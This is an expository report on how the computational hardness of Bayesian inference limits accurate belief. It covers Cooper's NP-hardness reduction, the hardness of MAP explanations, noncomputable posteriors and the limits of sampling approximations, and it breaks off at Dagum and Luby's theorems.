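# Computational Hardness of Bayesian Inference as a Limit on Accurate Belief

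## Bayesian inference, accuracy, and what makes a computation hard

Bayesian inference is a method for calculating how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. It starts from a model, which states how probable each hypothesis was beforehand and how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. The result, called the posterior probability, may take too long to compute to be useful. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that, for models written in one common form, the calculation is "NP-hard", which means roughly that no known method does it quickly in every case. Computer scientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers have disagreed ever since about how much this limits the accuracy of beliefs.

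### Bayes' rule

Write $P(H)$ for the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in (the prior) and $P(H \mid E)$ for its probability given the evidence $E$ (the posterior). Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E \mid H) + P(\text{not } H)\,P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the rule "a mathematical triviality", though a very useful one, because it is usually easier to find out how often a cause produces an effect than how often the effect comes from that cause. Medical screening is the standard example. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. If a patient tests positive, the numerator is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, the denominator is 0.009 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585, and the posterior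 probability of disease is 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%.

Many people expect an answer nearer 90%. The correct answer is easier to see with counts. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive, but so do 495 of the 9,900 healthy patients, so only 90 of the 585 patients who test positive have the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* gives a similar example for drug testing, in which 3% of a population uses heroin and a test has 95% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. A randomly chosen person who tests positive is a user with probability 0.227.

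### From one cause to fifty

With one hypothesis and one test, the whole calculation takes two multiplications, an addition and a division. Real questions involve many variables at once, and a full table of the probabilities for $n$ yes/no variables has $2^n$ entries. A Bayesian network is a way of avoiding that table. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of variables joined by arrows that never lead back to where they began, and each variable carries a small table of its own probabilities given the values of its parents (the variables whose arrows point into it). The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

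$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

According to *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, in many interesting cases the network reduces the size of the description from exponential in the number of variables to linear.

Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, illustrates inference with a small network of seven variables, adapted from Cooper. Metastatic cancer makes a brain tumor more likely and raises blood calcium, which Paget's disease can also raise. A tumor affects headaches, memory and the result of a CT scan, which also depends slightly on blood calcium. Twenty numbers are enough to fill the network's probability tables, although its variables have 192 joint settings.

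Suppose a patient has severe headaches and a positive scan, and the doctor wants the probability of a tumor. The tables give a probability of 8% before any evidence. The other four variables (cancer, Paget's disease, calcium and memory) are unobserved. The direct method evaluates the product formula for each of their 16 joint settings with a tumor present and adds the results, then does the same with the tumor absent. The sums are about 0.0478 and 0.0186, so the posterior is 0.0478 / (0.0478 + 0.0186), or about 72%.

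A sum of thirty-two terms is easy to compute, but each additional unobserved yes/no variable doubles the number of terms. With fifty unobserved causes, the sum has $2^{50}$ terms, about $10^{15}$. A machine that processed a billion terms a second would take thirteen days to compute it. With a hundred causes, the same machine would take about forty trillion years.

This much work is needed only if the sum is done term by term, and there are shortcuts. In the tumor network, for instance, memory drops out of the sum because its probabilities add up to 1 whatever the other variables do. How much work such shortcuts save depends largely on the shape of the graph, which a number called treewidth captures. The question of hardness still arises because a network small enough to print on a page can define a sum too long for any computer to carry out term by term.

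### Two ways to fall short of the truth

An agent's belief can be inaccurate because the agent lacks information or because it lacks computation.

If somebody flips a fair coin and hides it in a closed hand, the posterior probability of heads is one half, and an agent can't improve on that by thinking, only by seeing the coin. Now suppose the agent is given a 400-digit number that is the product of two large primes and is asked for the last digit of the smaller one. The number determines the answer, so there is no further evidence to gather. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, there are numbers of about this size whose factors we almost certainly couldn't find with all existing computers and algorithms. An agent who can't factor the number can do little better than assign equal probability to 1, 3, 7 and 9.

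Probability theory does not account for this predicament. If the evidence entails a hypothesis, the posterior probability of that hypothesis is 1, even if the deduction would take longer than the age of the universe. The posterior therefore already reflects every conclusion that follows from the model and the evidence. Its remaining uncertainty comes from missing information, and any difference between an agent's actual belief and the posterior is due to insufficient computation.

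(The model itself may also be wrong, in which case even the exact posterior can be badly off. That's a serious source of error in practice, but the hardness theorems are about something else: they take the model as given.)

We can put a number on the computational part. The usual way to score a probabilistic belief is log loss: when the truth comes out, the agent pays $-\log_2$ of the probability it had given to what turned out to be true. A belief of 1 in the truth costs nothing, a belief of one half costs 1 bit, and a belief of one in a thousand costs about 10 bits. Let $p$ be the posterior over the possible answers $x$, and let $q$ be what the agent actually believes. Averaged over the answers as the posterior weighs them, the agent's loss is $-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x)$. An agent that held the posterior itself would pay $-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. Subtract, and combine the logarithms:

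$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) + \sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative. Since $\ln t \le t - 1$, the negative of the divergence, which is the sum of $p \ln(q/p)$, is at most the sum of $q - p$, and that sum is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree. So no belief has a lower expected loss than the posterior, and the divergence is the extra expected loss an agent incurs by holding any other belief. This report calls it the excess log loss.

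For the patient with the positive test, $p$ is 0.154. Here is what several beliefs would cost, in bits:

| Belief that the patient has the disease | How someone might arrive at it | Expected log loss | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154 | applying Bayes' rule | 0.619 | 0 |
| 0.5 | calling it a toss-up | 1.000 | 0.381 |
| 0.01 | ignoring the test | 1.034 | 0.415 |
| 0.9 | mistaking the sensitivity for the posterior | 2.834 | 2.215 |

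The 0.619 bits in the top row are the loss due to missing information, and only further evidence can reduce it. For example, a second positive result from an independent test of the same kind would raise the posterior to about 77%. The last column shows the extra loss from not doing the calculation properly. Confident mistakes add the most, so a patient who jumps to 90% does far worse than one who stays undecided.

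The loss is 1 bit for the hidden coin, entirely because of missing information, and 2 bits for the last digit of the prime factor, entirely because of limited computation.

Calculating an agent's excess log loss requires the posterior, which nobody can compute in the cases of most interest. The excess loss is still well defined in those cases, and theorems can bound it, but an experimenter usually can't measure it directly.

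### What counts as fast

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require. It measures the number of steps an algorithm takes as a function of the size of its input. When the input is a number, its size is how many digits it has. When the input is a Bayesian network, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) defines its size as the total size of its probability tables.

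An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like $2^n$. When the input size goes from 50 to 100, $n^3$ grows eightfold and $2^n$ grows by a factor of about $10^{15}$. For example, Euclid's method can check whether two 400-digit numbers share a factor in at most about 2,000 divisions, but factoring one of them by trying every possible divisor could take around $10^{200}$ divisions.

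Theorists use polynomial time as the formal criterion for "feasible", as Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed in 1965. The criterion is rough, since an algorithm that needs $n^{1000}$ steps is polynomial but too slow to use, while one that needs $2^{0.000001n}$ steps is exponential but fast on any input likely to come up. It has lasted because algorithms with such extreme running times are rare, and because the same problems can be solved in polynomial time on all ordinary designs of computer.

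### Classes of hard problems

The basic classes contain yes/no questions. P is the class of problems that some algorithm answers correctly in polynomial time on every input. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, even if no fast way to find the proof is known. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a glance shows whether the pieces fit but finding the arrangement may take a very long search. The classic member of NP is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values makes a formula true, where the formula is built from yes/no variables with "and", "or" and "not". A proposed assignment is quick to check, but the obvious way to find one is to go through all $2^n$ assignments of the formula's $n$ variables.

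Theorists use reductions to compare the difficulty of two problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If one exists, a fast method for B also gives a fast method for A, since any instance of A can be translated into B and solved there. B is therefore at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that SAT is NP-complete. After that, a single reduction from SAT, or from any other problem known to be NP-hard, was enough to prove a new problem NP-hard. By 1972, Richard Karp had compiled a list of 21 such problems.

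Computing a posterior probability involves summing over many cases, so complexity classes based on counting describe its difficulty better than NP does. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly, such as the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. PP is the yes/no version, where the task is to decide whether more than half of the candidates are solutions. Its standard problem is Majsat, which is to decide whether most assignments satisfy a formula.

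Kwisthout gives a short reduction from SAT to Majsat. It takes a formula $\varphi$ with $n$ variables and adds a new variable $y$ to form "$\varphi$ or $y$", which has $2^{n+1}$ assignments. The half in which $y$ is true all satisfy the new formula. In the other half, an assignment satisfies it only if it satisfies $\varphi$. So more than half of all assignments satisfy the new formula exactly when $\varphi$ has at least one satisfying assignment. A fast method for Majsat would therefore give a fast method for SAT, which makes counting at least as hard as searching.

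The same example shows why sampling assignments at random and taking the majority result doesn't efficiently solve every problem in PP. If $\varphi$ has a single satisfying assignment, the majority is one half plus $1/2^{n+1}$, and it takes exponentially many samples to tell that apart from an even split.

Randomness helps with some problems, and theorists have classes for these too. A problem is in RP (randomized polynomial time) if a fast algorithm that flips coins is always right when the answer is "no" and is right at least half the time when the answer is "yes". Running it twenty times reduces the chance of missing a "yes" to less than one in a million. Huggins reports that complexity theorists believe RP is no larger than P. If so, coin-flipping may be convenient, but every problem in RP also has a fast algorithm that doesn't use it.

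### What an NP-hardness result leaves open

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. If they were equal, every NP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and an NP-hardness theorem would no longer be a reason to call a problem infeasible. The evidence that they differ is mostly that able people have tried for decades to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, where one would be very valuable, and have failed. This is good evidence, and most theorists accept the conclusion. But any claim that a problem has no fast algorithm because it is NP-hard still assumes that P ≠ NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for these problems, and wouldn't by itself show that they take exponential time.

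If P and NP differ, an NP-hardness theorem rules out only polynomial-time algorithms that are correct on *every* input. Each fast algorithm must fail on some inputs, but these may be rare or bizarre, and a different fast algorithm may handle them. A single case can't be NP-hard, because hardness is a property of an infinite family of problems. As Mole points out, any particular set of instances becomes easy if someone works out the answers in advance and stores them in a table. An NP-hardness theorem therefore can't show that one particular patient's diagnosis is too hard to compute.

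Theorists call this worst-case hardness. Mole uses the video game Tetris to illustrate how little we can infer from it about ordinary experience. Calculating, even approximately, how many lines a player can complete with a given sequence of blocks is hard in the worst case, because one can encode difficult logic problems as sequences of blocks. But the proof relies on sequences built to be difficult, so it doesn't establish whether the random ones players get are hard. Similarly, SAT is the original NP-complete problem, but known algorithms solve large classes of practically interesting instances in polynomial time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

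Average-case hardness is a stronger property. A problem is hard on average, for a given probability distribution over inputs, if every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of the inputs drawn from that distribution. The distribution matters, as factoring shows. Finding some factor of a random whole number is often trivial, because half of all whole numbers are even, but nobody knows a fast method that factors even a modest fraction of the products of two large random primes. Cryptographers depend on average-case hardness, because a code that is hard to break for only a few unusual messages is useless. They formalize what they need as a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to undo on almost all random inputs. For the inference problems that people meet in daily life, nobody knows the distribution, and Mole concludes that we still know rather little about how likely we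 are to avoid the hard cases.

### Four views of the consequences

On one view, no agent with realistic resources can count on holding accurate beliefs across all the models it might have to reason with. Kwisthout makes a similar claim about finding the most probable explanation of some evidence, because even finding a "good enough" explanation is NP-hard. He calls the reply that the mind simply approximates "fundamentally flawed".

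Others hold that real problems have structure that removes the difficulty. Kwisthout is also in this group, because he traces the hardness to networks of unconstrained form. Huggins stresses an algorithm by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby that approximates posteriors quickly when the values in the network's probability tables are not too extreme.

On one view, which has its roots in cryptography, the limit on accurate belief comes from problems that are hard on average, and worst-case theorems are weak evidence about that limit. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved one of the results behind this view in 1990. In Mole's summary, they showed that if nothing in our surroundings does infeasible amounts of computing to make our problems easy or hard, there is sometimes no feasible way to improve our chances of escaping the worst case.

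The remaining view changes the standard to the best belief that an agent with the same computing power could have reached. It comes from the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which several cognitive scientists took up at the end of the twentieth century because of results like Cooper's.

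## The case for a general limit: exact inference is NP-hard

The argument that no agent can count on accurate beliefs begins with a theorem in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990). Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard when the network may have any shape and any of its variables may be evidence. The proof turns a logic problem into a network so that computing one probability in the network also solves the logic problem.

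### From a formula to a network

The logic problem is 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability that is also NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause is an "or" of at most three variables or negated variables. Here is a small one, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

$$\varphi = (x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3)$$

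The network for a formula has three layers:

1. Each variable of the formula becomes a node without parents that is true with probability 1/2, like a fair coin.
2. Each clause becomes a node whose parents are the coins for the variables in it. Its table contains only zeros and ones. The node is certain to be true if the coins make the clause true, and certain to be false otherwise.
3. A chain of AND nodes collects the clauses. The first AND node is true if clauses 1 and 2 are both true, the next is true if the first AND node and clause 3 are both true, and so on. The last node in the chain is $Y$.

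The example has only two clauses, so its chain is a single node, and $Y$ is true when both clauses are.

To find the probability of $Y$, go through the ways the coins can land. With $n$ coins, each outcome has probability $1/2^n$. The other nodes add no randomness, since the coins fix all their values. An outcome therefore contributes $1/2^n$ to the probability of $Y$ if it satisfies the formula and nothing if it doesn't. Writing $\#\varphi$ for the number of satisfying assignments, we get

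$$\Pr(Y = \text{true}) = \frac{\#\varphi}{2^n}$$

In the example, the first clause fails only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are false and $x_3$ is true, and the second fails only when $x_1$ is true and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are false. The other six of the eight outcomes satisfy both clauses, so the probability of $Y$ is 6/8.

A single satisfying assignment is enough to make the probability of $Y$ positive, so that probability is above 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast method for exact inference on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and through 3-SAT every problem in NP, so exact inference is NP-hard.

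The query about $Y$ involves no evidence, whereas a Bayesian agent usually wants a posterior. One more coin takes care of that. Add a fair coin $Z$ and a node $W$ that is true if $Y$ or $Z$ is true, and suppose the agent observes that $W$ is true. All $2^n$ outcomes with $Z$ true agree with this observation, as do $\#\varphi$ of the outcomes with $Z$ false, so

$$\Pr(Z = \text{true} \mid W = \text{true}) = \frac{2^n}{2^n + \#\varphi}$$

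In the example, this probability is 8/14, or about 57%. The probability equals 1 exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. An agent that could always tell whether its evidence makes $Z$ certain could therefore solve 3-SAT.

### Why the AND nodes form a chain

The reduction is now a student exercise. *Investigate the complexity of exact inference*, from an online textbook collection, asks for a proof along these lines and suggests one node for each variable, one for each clause and one for the conjunction of all the clauses. The proof fails if we follow this hint literally, because a node's table needs a row for every combination of its parents' values. The table for a conjunction node with $m$ clauses as parents therefore has $2^m$ rows, or about $10^{30}$ for a formula with 100 clauses.

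One problem is that a reduction has to run in polynomial time, and writing out a table with $2^m$ rows takes exponential time. The other problem is that we measure speed relative to the total size of the tables. A formula with $m$ clauses has at most $3m$ variables, so trying every assignment takes at most about $2^{3m} = (2^m)^3$ steps, which is only cubic in the number of rows. Brute force would therefore count as a fast algorithm on these networks, and a proof that used them would not show that inference is hard.

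The chain solves both problems. For 100 clauses, it has 99 AND nodes with four rows each. The clause nodes have at most eight rows each, and there are at most 300 coins, so the whole network needs fewer than 1,500 rows.

The chain also strengthens the theorem, because it leaves no node in the finished network with more than three parents or more than two values. Inference therefore stays hard even if every variable depends directly on only a few others. According to *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, small changes to Cooper's proof restrict the shape of the network further.

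### Harder than NP

After Cooper, other researchers located the difficulty of exact inference more precisely and found that it depends on the question. The main results are these:

| Question about a network | Matching question about a formula | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is this probability above 0? | Does any assignment satisfy it? | NP-complete |
| Does any complete explanation have probability above $p$? | Does any assignment satisfy it? | NP-complete |
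| Is this probability above $q$? | Do more than half of the assignments satisfy it? | PP-complete |
| What exactly is this probability? | How many assignments satisfy it? | #P-complete |
| Do any values of *some* variables, with the others summed out, have probability above $p$? | Can we fix some variables so that more than half of the assignments to the rest satisfy it? | NP^PP-complete |

The first question belongs to NP because a "yes" has a short proof, which is one complete setting of the variables that fits the query and has no zero among its table entries. Computing the exact probability is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments, because multiplying the probability of $Y$ by $2^n$ gives their number.

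Comparing a probability with a few thresholds is enough to find its exact value, so comparing is not much easier than computing. In the example, the number of satisfying assignments lies between 0 and 8. The probability of $Y$ is above 4/8, so the number is at least 5. It is not above 6/8, so the number is 5 or 6. It is above 5/8, so the number is 6. With $n$ variables, $n + 1$ comparisons are always enough.

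To see why threshold questions belong to PP, recall that a PP problem is one where a fast randomized procedure says "yes" more than half the time exactly when "yes" is correct. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, describe a procedure of this kind. Suppose the question is whether hypothesis $h$ has probability above $q$, with no evidence. Draw a random value for each variable in turn, parents before children. If the result agrees with $h$, say "yes" with probability $1 - q/2$, and otherwise with probability $1/2 - q/2$. The overall probability of "yes" is then

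$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Pr(h) - q}{2}$$

which is above one half exactly when $\Pr(h)$ is above $q$.

Bodlaender and colleagues use a similar rule when there is evidence $e$, but the margin over one half then also shrinks in proportion to $\Pr(e)$, because most random draws disagree with what the agent has seen. If the evidence consists of fifty independent findings, each with probability one half, $\Pr(e)$ is $2^{-50}$, and the margin is too small to detect in any realistic number of runs.

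PP-hardness can also be understood through a network that Bodlaender and colleagues build to imitate a computer with access to random coin flips. The network has nodes for each cell of the computer's memory at each time step, arrows from one step to the next, and at most three parents for any node. The probability of its final node is the probability that the computer answers "yes". A network can therefore encode any short randomized computation, and computing the final node's probability shows how that computation usually ends.

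(A technical point about the third row of the table is that the formulas must be allowed long clauses. If every clause has at most three variables, as in Cooper's construction, a linear-time algorithm can decide whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula, although counting them exactly remains hard. Park and Darwiche (2004), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, use a version of the reduction in which every "and", "or" and "not" has its own node, so it covers formulas of any form.)

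NP-hardness and PP-hardness both rule out fast algorithms on the usual assumptions, but they differ in what would follow if those assumptions failed. If P = NP, the first two questions in the table would have fast algorithms. Nobody knows whether computing probabilities would too, since P = NP isn't known to imply P = PP. So the case against fast exact inference is somewhat stronger than the case against fast algorithms for satisfiability.

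### Counting is hard even when searching is easy

If inference were hard only because it contains a hard logic problem, an agent whose knowledge took a simpler logical form would not face this limit.

Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showed that counting satisfying assignments is intractable for two very simple kinds of formula, even though deciding whether they are satisfiable is easy. In a Horn formula, each clause has at most one variable without a "not", which suits rules such as "if the patient has A and B, then the patient has C". A linear-time algorithm can decide whether a Horn formula is satisfiable. A monotone formula contains no "not", so setting every variable to true always satisfies it. Counting is intractable for both kinds even when the clauses are very short and each variable occurs only a few times.

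As an example of the monotone case, suppose a security company wants each road in a region to have a guard in at least one of the two towns it connects, which gives one two-variable clause per road. Placing a guard in every town would meet this requirement. Now suppose each town flips a coin to decide whether to hire a guard. To find the probability that every road is covered, the company would have to count the arrangements that cover every road, and no known method does that efficiently for every road map.

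So an agent can see at once that something is possible and still be unable to work out how probable it is. Roth's result also blocks one natural reply to Cooper, which is that people store what they know as simple if–then rules. Exact probabilities can be out of reach for rules of that form too. (Roth did find some more restricted classes of formula for which counting is fast.)

### Finding the best explanation

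An agent often wants the most probable explanation of its evidence and doesn't need the probability of that explanation. This task has two versions. The most probable explanation (MPE) assigns a value to every unobserved variable. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis assigns values only to the variables of interest and sums over the others.

The two can disagree, as the brain-tumor network from the previous section illustrates. Suppose again that the patient has severe headaches and a positive scan. Two complete explanations tie as the most probable, each with a posterior probability of about 14%. In both, the patient has metastatic cancer, raised calcium and a tumor, but not Paget's disease. They differ only in whether the patient's memory is impaired, which is equally likely either way given a tumor. But the posterior probability of metastatic cancer is only about 44%, because the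 explanations without cancer are together more probable than those with it, even though each is less probable than the best explanation with cancer. A doctor who relied on the best complete explanation would diagnose cancer when the patient probably doesn't have it. Park and Darwiche warn that values taken from an MPE solution are usually not the most probable ones for the variables of interest.

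The MPE is the easier of the two to find. The probability of a complete explanation is a single product of table entries, so a proposed explanation is quick to check, and the yes/no version of the problem is NP-complete. Even so, Kwisthout (2015) reports in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to get even one variable of the MPE right.

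With MAP, even checking a proposal is hard, because finding its probability requires summing over all the remaining variables. Such problems belong to the class NP^PP, which contains the problems that would be in NP if the checker could get answers to PP questions in a single step. Park and Darwiche prove that MAP is complete for this class, and the small formula from the start of this section can illustrate their argument. Suppose we want the most probable value for $x_2$, with $Y$ true as evidence and $x_1$ and $x_3$ summed out. If $x_2$ is true, all four settings of the other two variables satisfy the formula, for a joint probability of 4/8. If $x_2$ is false, only two settings do, for a joint probability of 2/8. In general, when $k$ variables are to be explained, a choice of values for them has joint probability above $1/2^{k+1}$ exactly when more than half of the settings of the other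 variables satisfy the formula. Here that threshold is 1/4, which the probability for $x_2$ true exceeds and the probability for $x_2$ false only equals.

Under the usual complexity assumptions, MAP is hardest when it has both variables to explain and variables to sum out. With no variables to explain, it is an ordinary probability query, which is PP-complete, and with none to sum out, it is MPE, which is NP-complete. According to *Finding dissimilar explanations in Bayesian networks* (2018), finding the $m$-th best MAP explanation is in a still higher complexity class.

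Simplifying the network helps less with MAP than with ordinary probability queries. Park and Darwiche show that MAP remains NP^PP-complete even when the network is only two layers deep, all variables are binary, there is no evidence, and every probability is arbitrarily close to 1/2. Ordinary queries are easy under the same restrictions.

MAP is also hard on polytrees, which are networks with at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Park (2002), in *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods*, proved this with a network that represents choosing a clause of a formula at random and checking the variables one at a time for one that makes the clause true. The values most likely to pass this check are those that satisfy the most clauses, and finding them is a known NP-hard problem. On the same network, computing the probability that any given values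 pass takes only linear time.

### Posteriors that no algorithm can compute

In all these networks each variable has finitely many values, so an agent with unlimited patience could carry out the whole sum and get the right answer. With continuous variables, even unlimited patience may not be enough. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, proved that for some models no algorithm computes the posterior at all, however long it runs. (A conference version followed in 2011 as *Noncomputable Conditional Distributions*.)

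The models are computable, meaning that a program with access to random coin flips can generate samples from them to any accuracy. Conditioning on the exact value of a continuous variable causes the problem. Each exact value has probability zero, so the ratio in Bayes' rule becomes 0/0, and mathematicians need a more abstract definition of conditional probability, which doesn't give a method for computing it.

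A simplified version of their construction uses a numbered list of all computer programs. It picks program $n$ with probability $1/2^n$, then generates an endless string of binary digits by flipping a fair coin for each, except that if program $n$ stops after exactly $t$ steps, digit $t$ is 1 with probability 1/3. The string defines a number $X$ between 0 and 1. Sampling from this model is easy because it only requires running the program one more step before generating each digit.

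Now suppose an agent learns $X$ exactly and wants to know which program produced it. Compared with fair flips, the probability of the digits under program $n$ changes by a factor of 4/3 if the program stops at step $t$ and digit $t$ is 0, and by 2/3 if it stops and the digit is 1. If the program never stops, the factor is 1. Let $m$ be the number of some program that we know runs forever. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(n \mid X)}{\Pr(m \mid X)} = 2^{m-n} \times \left(1,\ \tfrac{4}{3}\ \text{or}\ \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

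An agent that could compute these posteriors, even roughly, could tell whether any given program ever stops. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. An algorithm that is also given the random digits of $X$ still can't solve it.

Ackerman and colleagues also show that the posterior can be non-computable even when it varies smoothly with the observed value. The result depends heavily on the observation being exact, though. They prove that the posterior is computable for discrete variables, for models with a computable conditional density, and for measurements blurred by independent noise with a bounded, computable density. Real instruments are noisy, so the result gives little reason to think that a scientist with a thermometer faces an uncomputable question. It is mainly a problem for people who want to write one piece of software that does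 inference on every model a programmer can specify.

### What follows for an agent

Unless P = NP, no procedure that runs in polynomial time gives the exact posterior on every network. This applies to any such procedure, whether it is carried out by a person, a trained neural network or a hand-written program. Randomized polynomial-time procedures can't do this either unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an arbitrarily small chance of error. Most theorists consider this containment about as unlikely as P = NP.

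Every fast procedure must fail on infinitely many networks, because if it failed on only finitely many, someone could repair it by storing the right answers for those. The failures could still be a tiny share of all networks.

To derive a limit on an agent's beliefs from this result, we need the further premise that the agent may have to reason with any network. Cooper's proof provides no evidence for that premise. Its hard cases are logic puzzles built from fair coin flips and exact rules, and a doctor might never encounter one in an entire career.

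Hardness is a property of whole families of networks, so any single network may be easy, even a huge one. For example, a formula might have a thousand three-variable clauses, no two of which share a variable. Its network has 3,000 coins and so $2^{3000}$ outcomes to sum over. But the clauses are independent and each is true with probability 7/8, so the probability of $Y$ is easy to calculate as $(7/8)^{1000}$, or about $10^{-58}$. The difficulty depends on how the clauses overlap, and treewidth is one measure of that.

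The theorem's standard is also very strict, because any answer that isn't exact is a failure. Suppose a formula with 100 variables has either one satisfying assignment or none. An agent that skips the search and gives $Y$ a probability of $2^{-100}$ has an excess log loss of at most about $10^{-30}$ bits, which could hardly matter to anyone. So Cooper's theorem can't by itself show that an agent's beliefs must be far from the posterior. The case for a general limit therefore also requires a proof that good approximations are hard to find, which Paul Dagum and Michael Luby gave in 1993.

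## Why approximation does not remove the hardness

Few people need an exact probability. A doctor who knows that the probability of a tumor is between 71% and 73% knows enough to act. When there is no evidence to account for, fast algorithms can estimate probabilities to within any fixed error on every network.

### What sampling can do

Forward sampling goes through the variables of a network, parents before children, and draws a value for each one at random from its table. Each pass produces one sample, a complete state of affairs, and each state comes up with the probability the network assigns it. Over many samples, the fraction in which a hypothesis is true approximates its probability.

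Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives the number of samples needed. If the true probability is $p$ and the fraction among $N$ samples is $\hat p$, then

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence means $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a right-hand side of 0.05, which gives $N = \ln(40)/0.0002$, or about 18,400 samples. A larger network makes each sample slower to draw but doesn't require more samples, because the formula doesn't include the network's size. A fast machine can draw 18,400 samples of a hundred variables in a fraction of a second, but it would need trillions of years to add up $2^{100}$ terms.

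Sampling works on Cooper's networks too. In terms of counting, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ random assignments are enough to estimate the number of satisfying assignments to within $\varepsilon 2^n$, according to a comment in the online discussion *how hard is approximate sat*.

The same samples show whether a probability is above one half, unless the margin is very small. In *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout and de Campos use the size of this margin to distinguish BPP from PP.

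### Rare evidence

The simplest way to account for evidence is rejection sampling, which draws forward samples and discards those that don't match the evidence. In the brain-tumor network, the probability of having both severe headaches and a positive scan is about 6.6%, so about one draw in fifteen is kept. Getting the 18,400 samples we need therefore takes about 280,000 draws.

The fifty independent findings from the previous section have a joint probability of $2^{-50}$, so rejection sampling keeps about one draw in $10^{15}$. A machine making a billion draws a second would take about thirteen days to produce each kept sample, and about 660 years to produce 18,400 of them. The more an agent has observed, the less probable its total evidence was beforehand, so rejection sampling gets slower as the agent learns more.

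Likelihood weighting, a cleverer method, fixes the observed variables at their observed values, draws only the others, and weights each sample by the probability of the evidence given the values drawn. If the fifty findings are coin flips unconnected to anything else, every sample gets the same weight and no samples are wasted. But the agent might instead observe that $Y$ is true in the network for a formula with a hundred variables and one satisfying assignment. A sample then has weight zero unless the values drawn satisfy the formula, which happens on average once in $2^{100}$ draws.

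Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, explain why both methods can take exponential time on rare evidence. Each estimates the probability of the hypothesis together with the evidence, estimates the probability of the evidence alone, and divides. To estimate a probability $\phi$ to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its value, with a chance $\delta$ of failure, the standard bound on the number of samples is

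$$N = \frac{4}{\varepsilon^2 \phi}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For 10% accuracy and 95% confidence, $N$ is about 3,000 samples if $\phi$ is one half and about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ if $\phi$ is $2^{-50}$. The formula is also circular, because calculating $N$ requires $\phi$, the probability the agent is trying to estimate. Dagum and Chavez add that even deciding whether $N$ is finite is NP-hard, since that depends on whether $\phi$ is zero.

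Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids rejections by starting from a state that agrees with the evidence and changing it a little at a time, so that in the long run it visits each state in proportion to its posterior probability. But this can take a very long time. If a formula has only two satisfying assignments, which differ in every variable, a walk that changes one variable at a time cannot get from one to the other without violating the evidence.

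These are failures of particular algorithms, and somebody might invent a better one. Dagum and Luby's theorems are about all algorithms.

### Dagum and Luby's theorems

Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, considered two kinds of approximation. Let $p$ be the true probability and $V$ the estimate. An absolute approximation is within a fixed distance of the truth, and a relative approximation is within a fixed factor of it:

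$$p - \varepsilon \le V \le p + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \frac{p}{1+\varepsilon} \le V \le p(1+\varepsilon)$$

If a disease has a probability of 0.001 and the estimate is 0.009, the absolute error is only 0.008, but the estimate is nine times the true probability.

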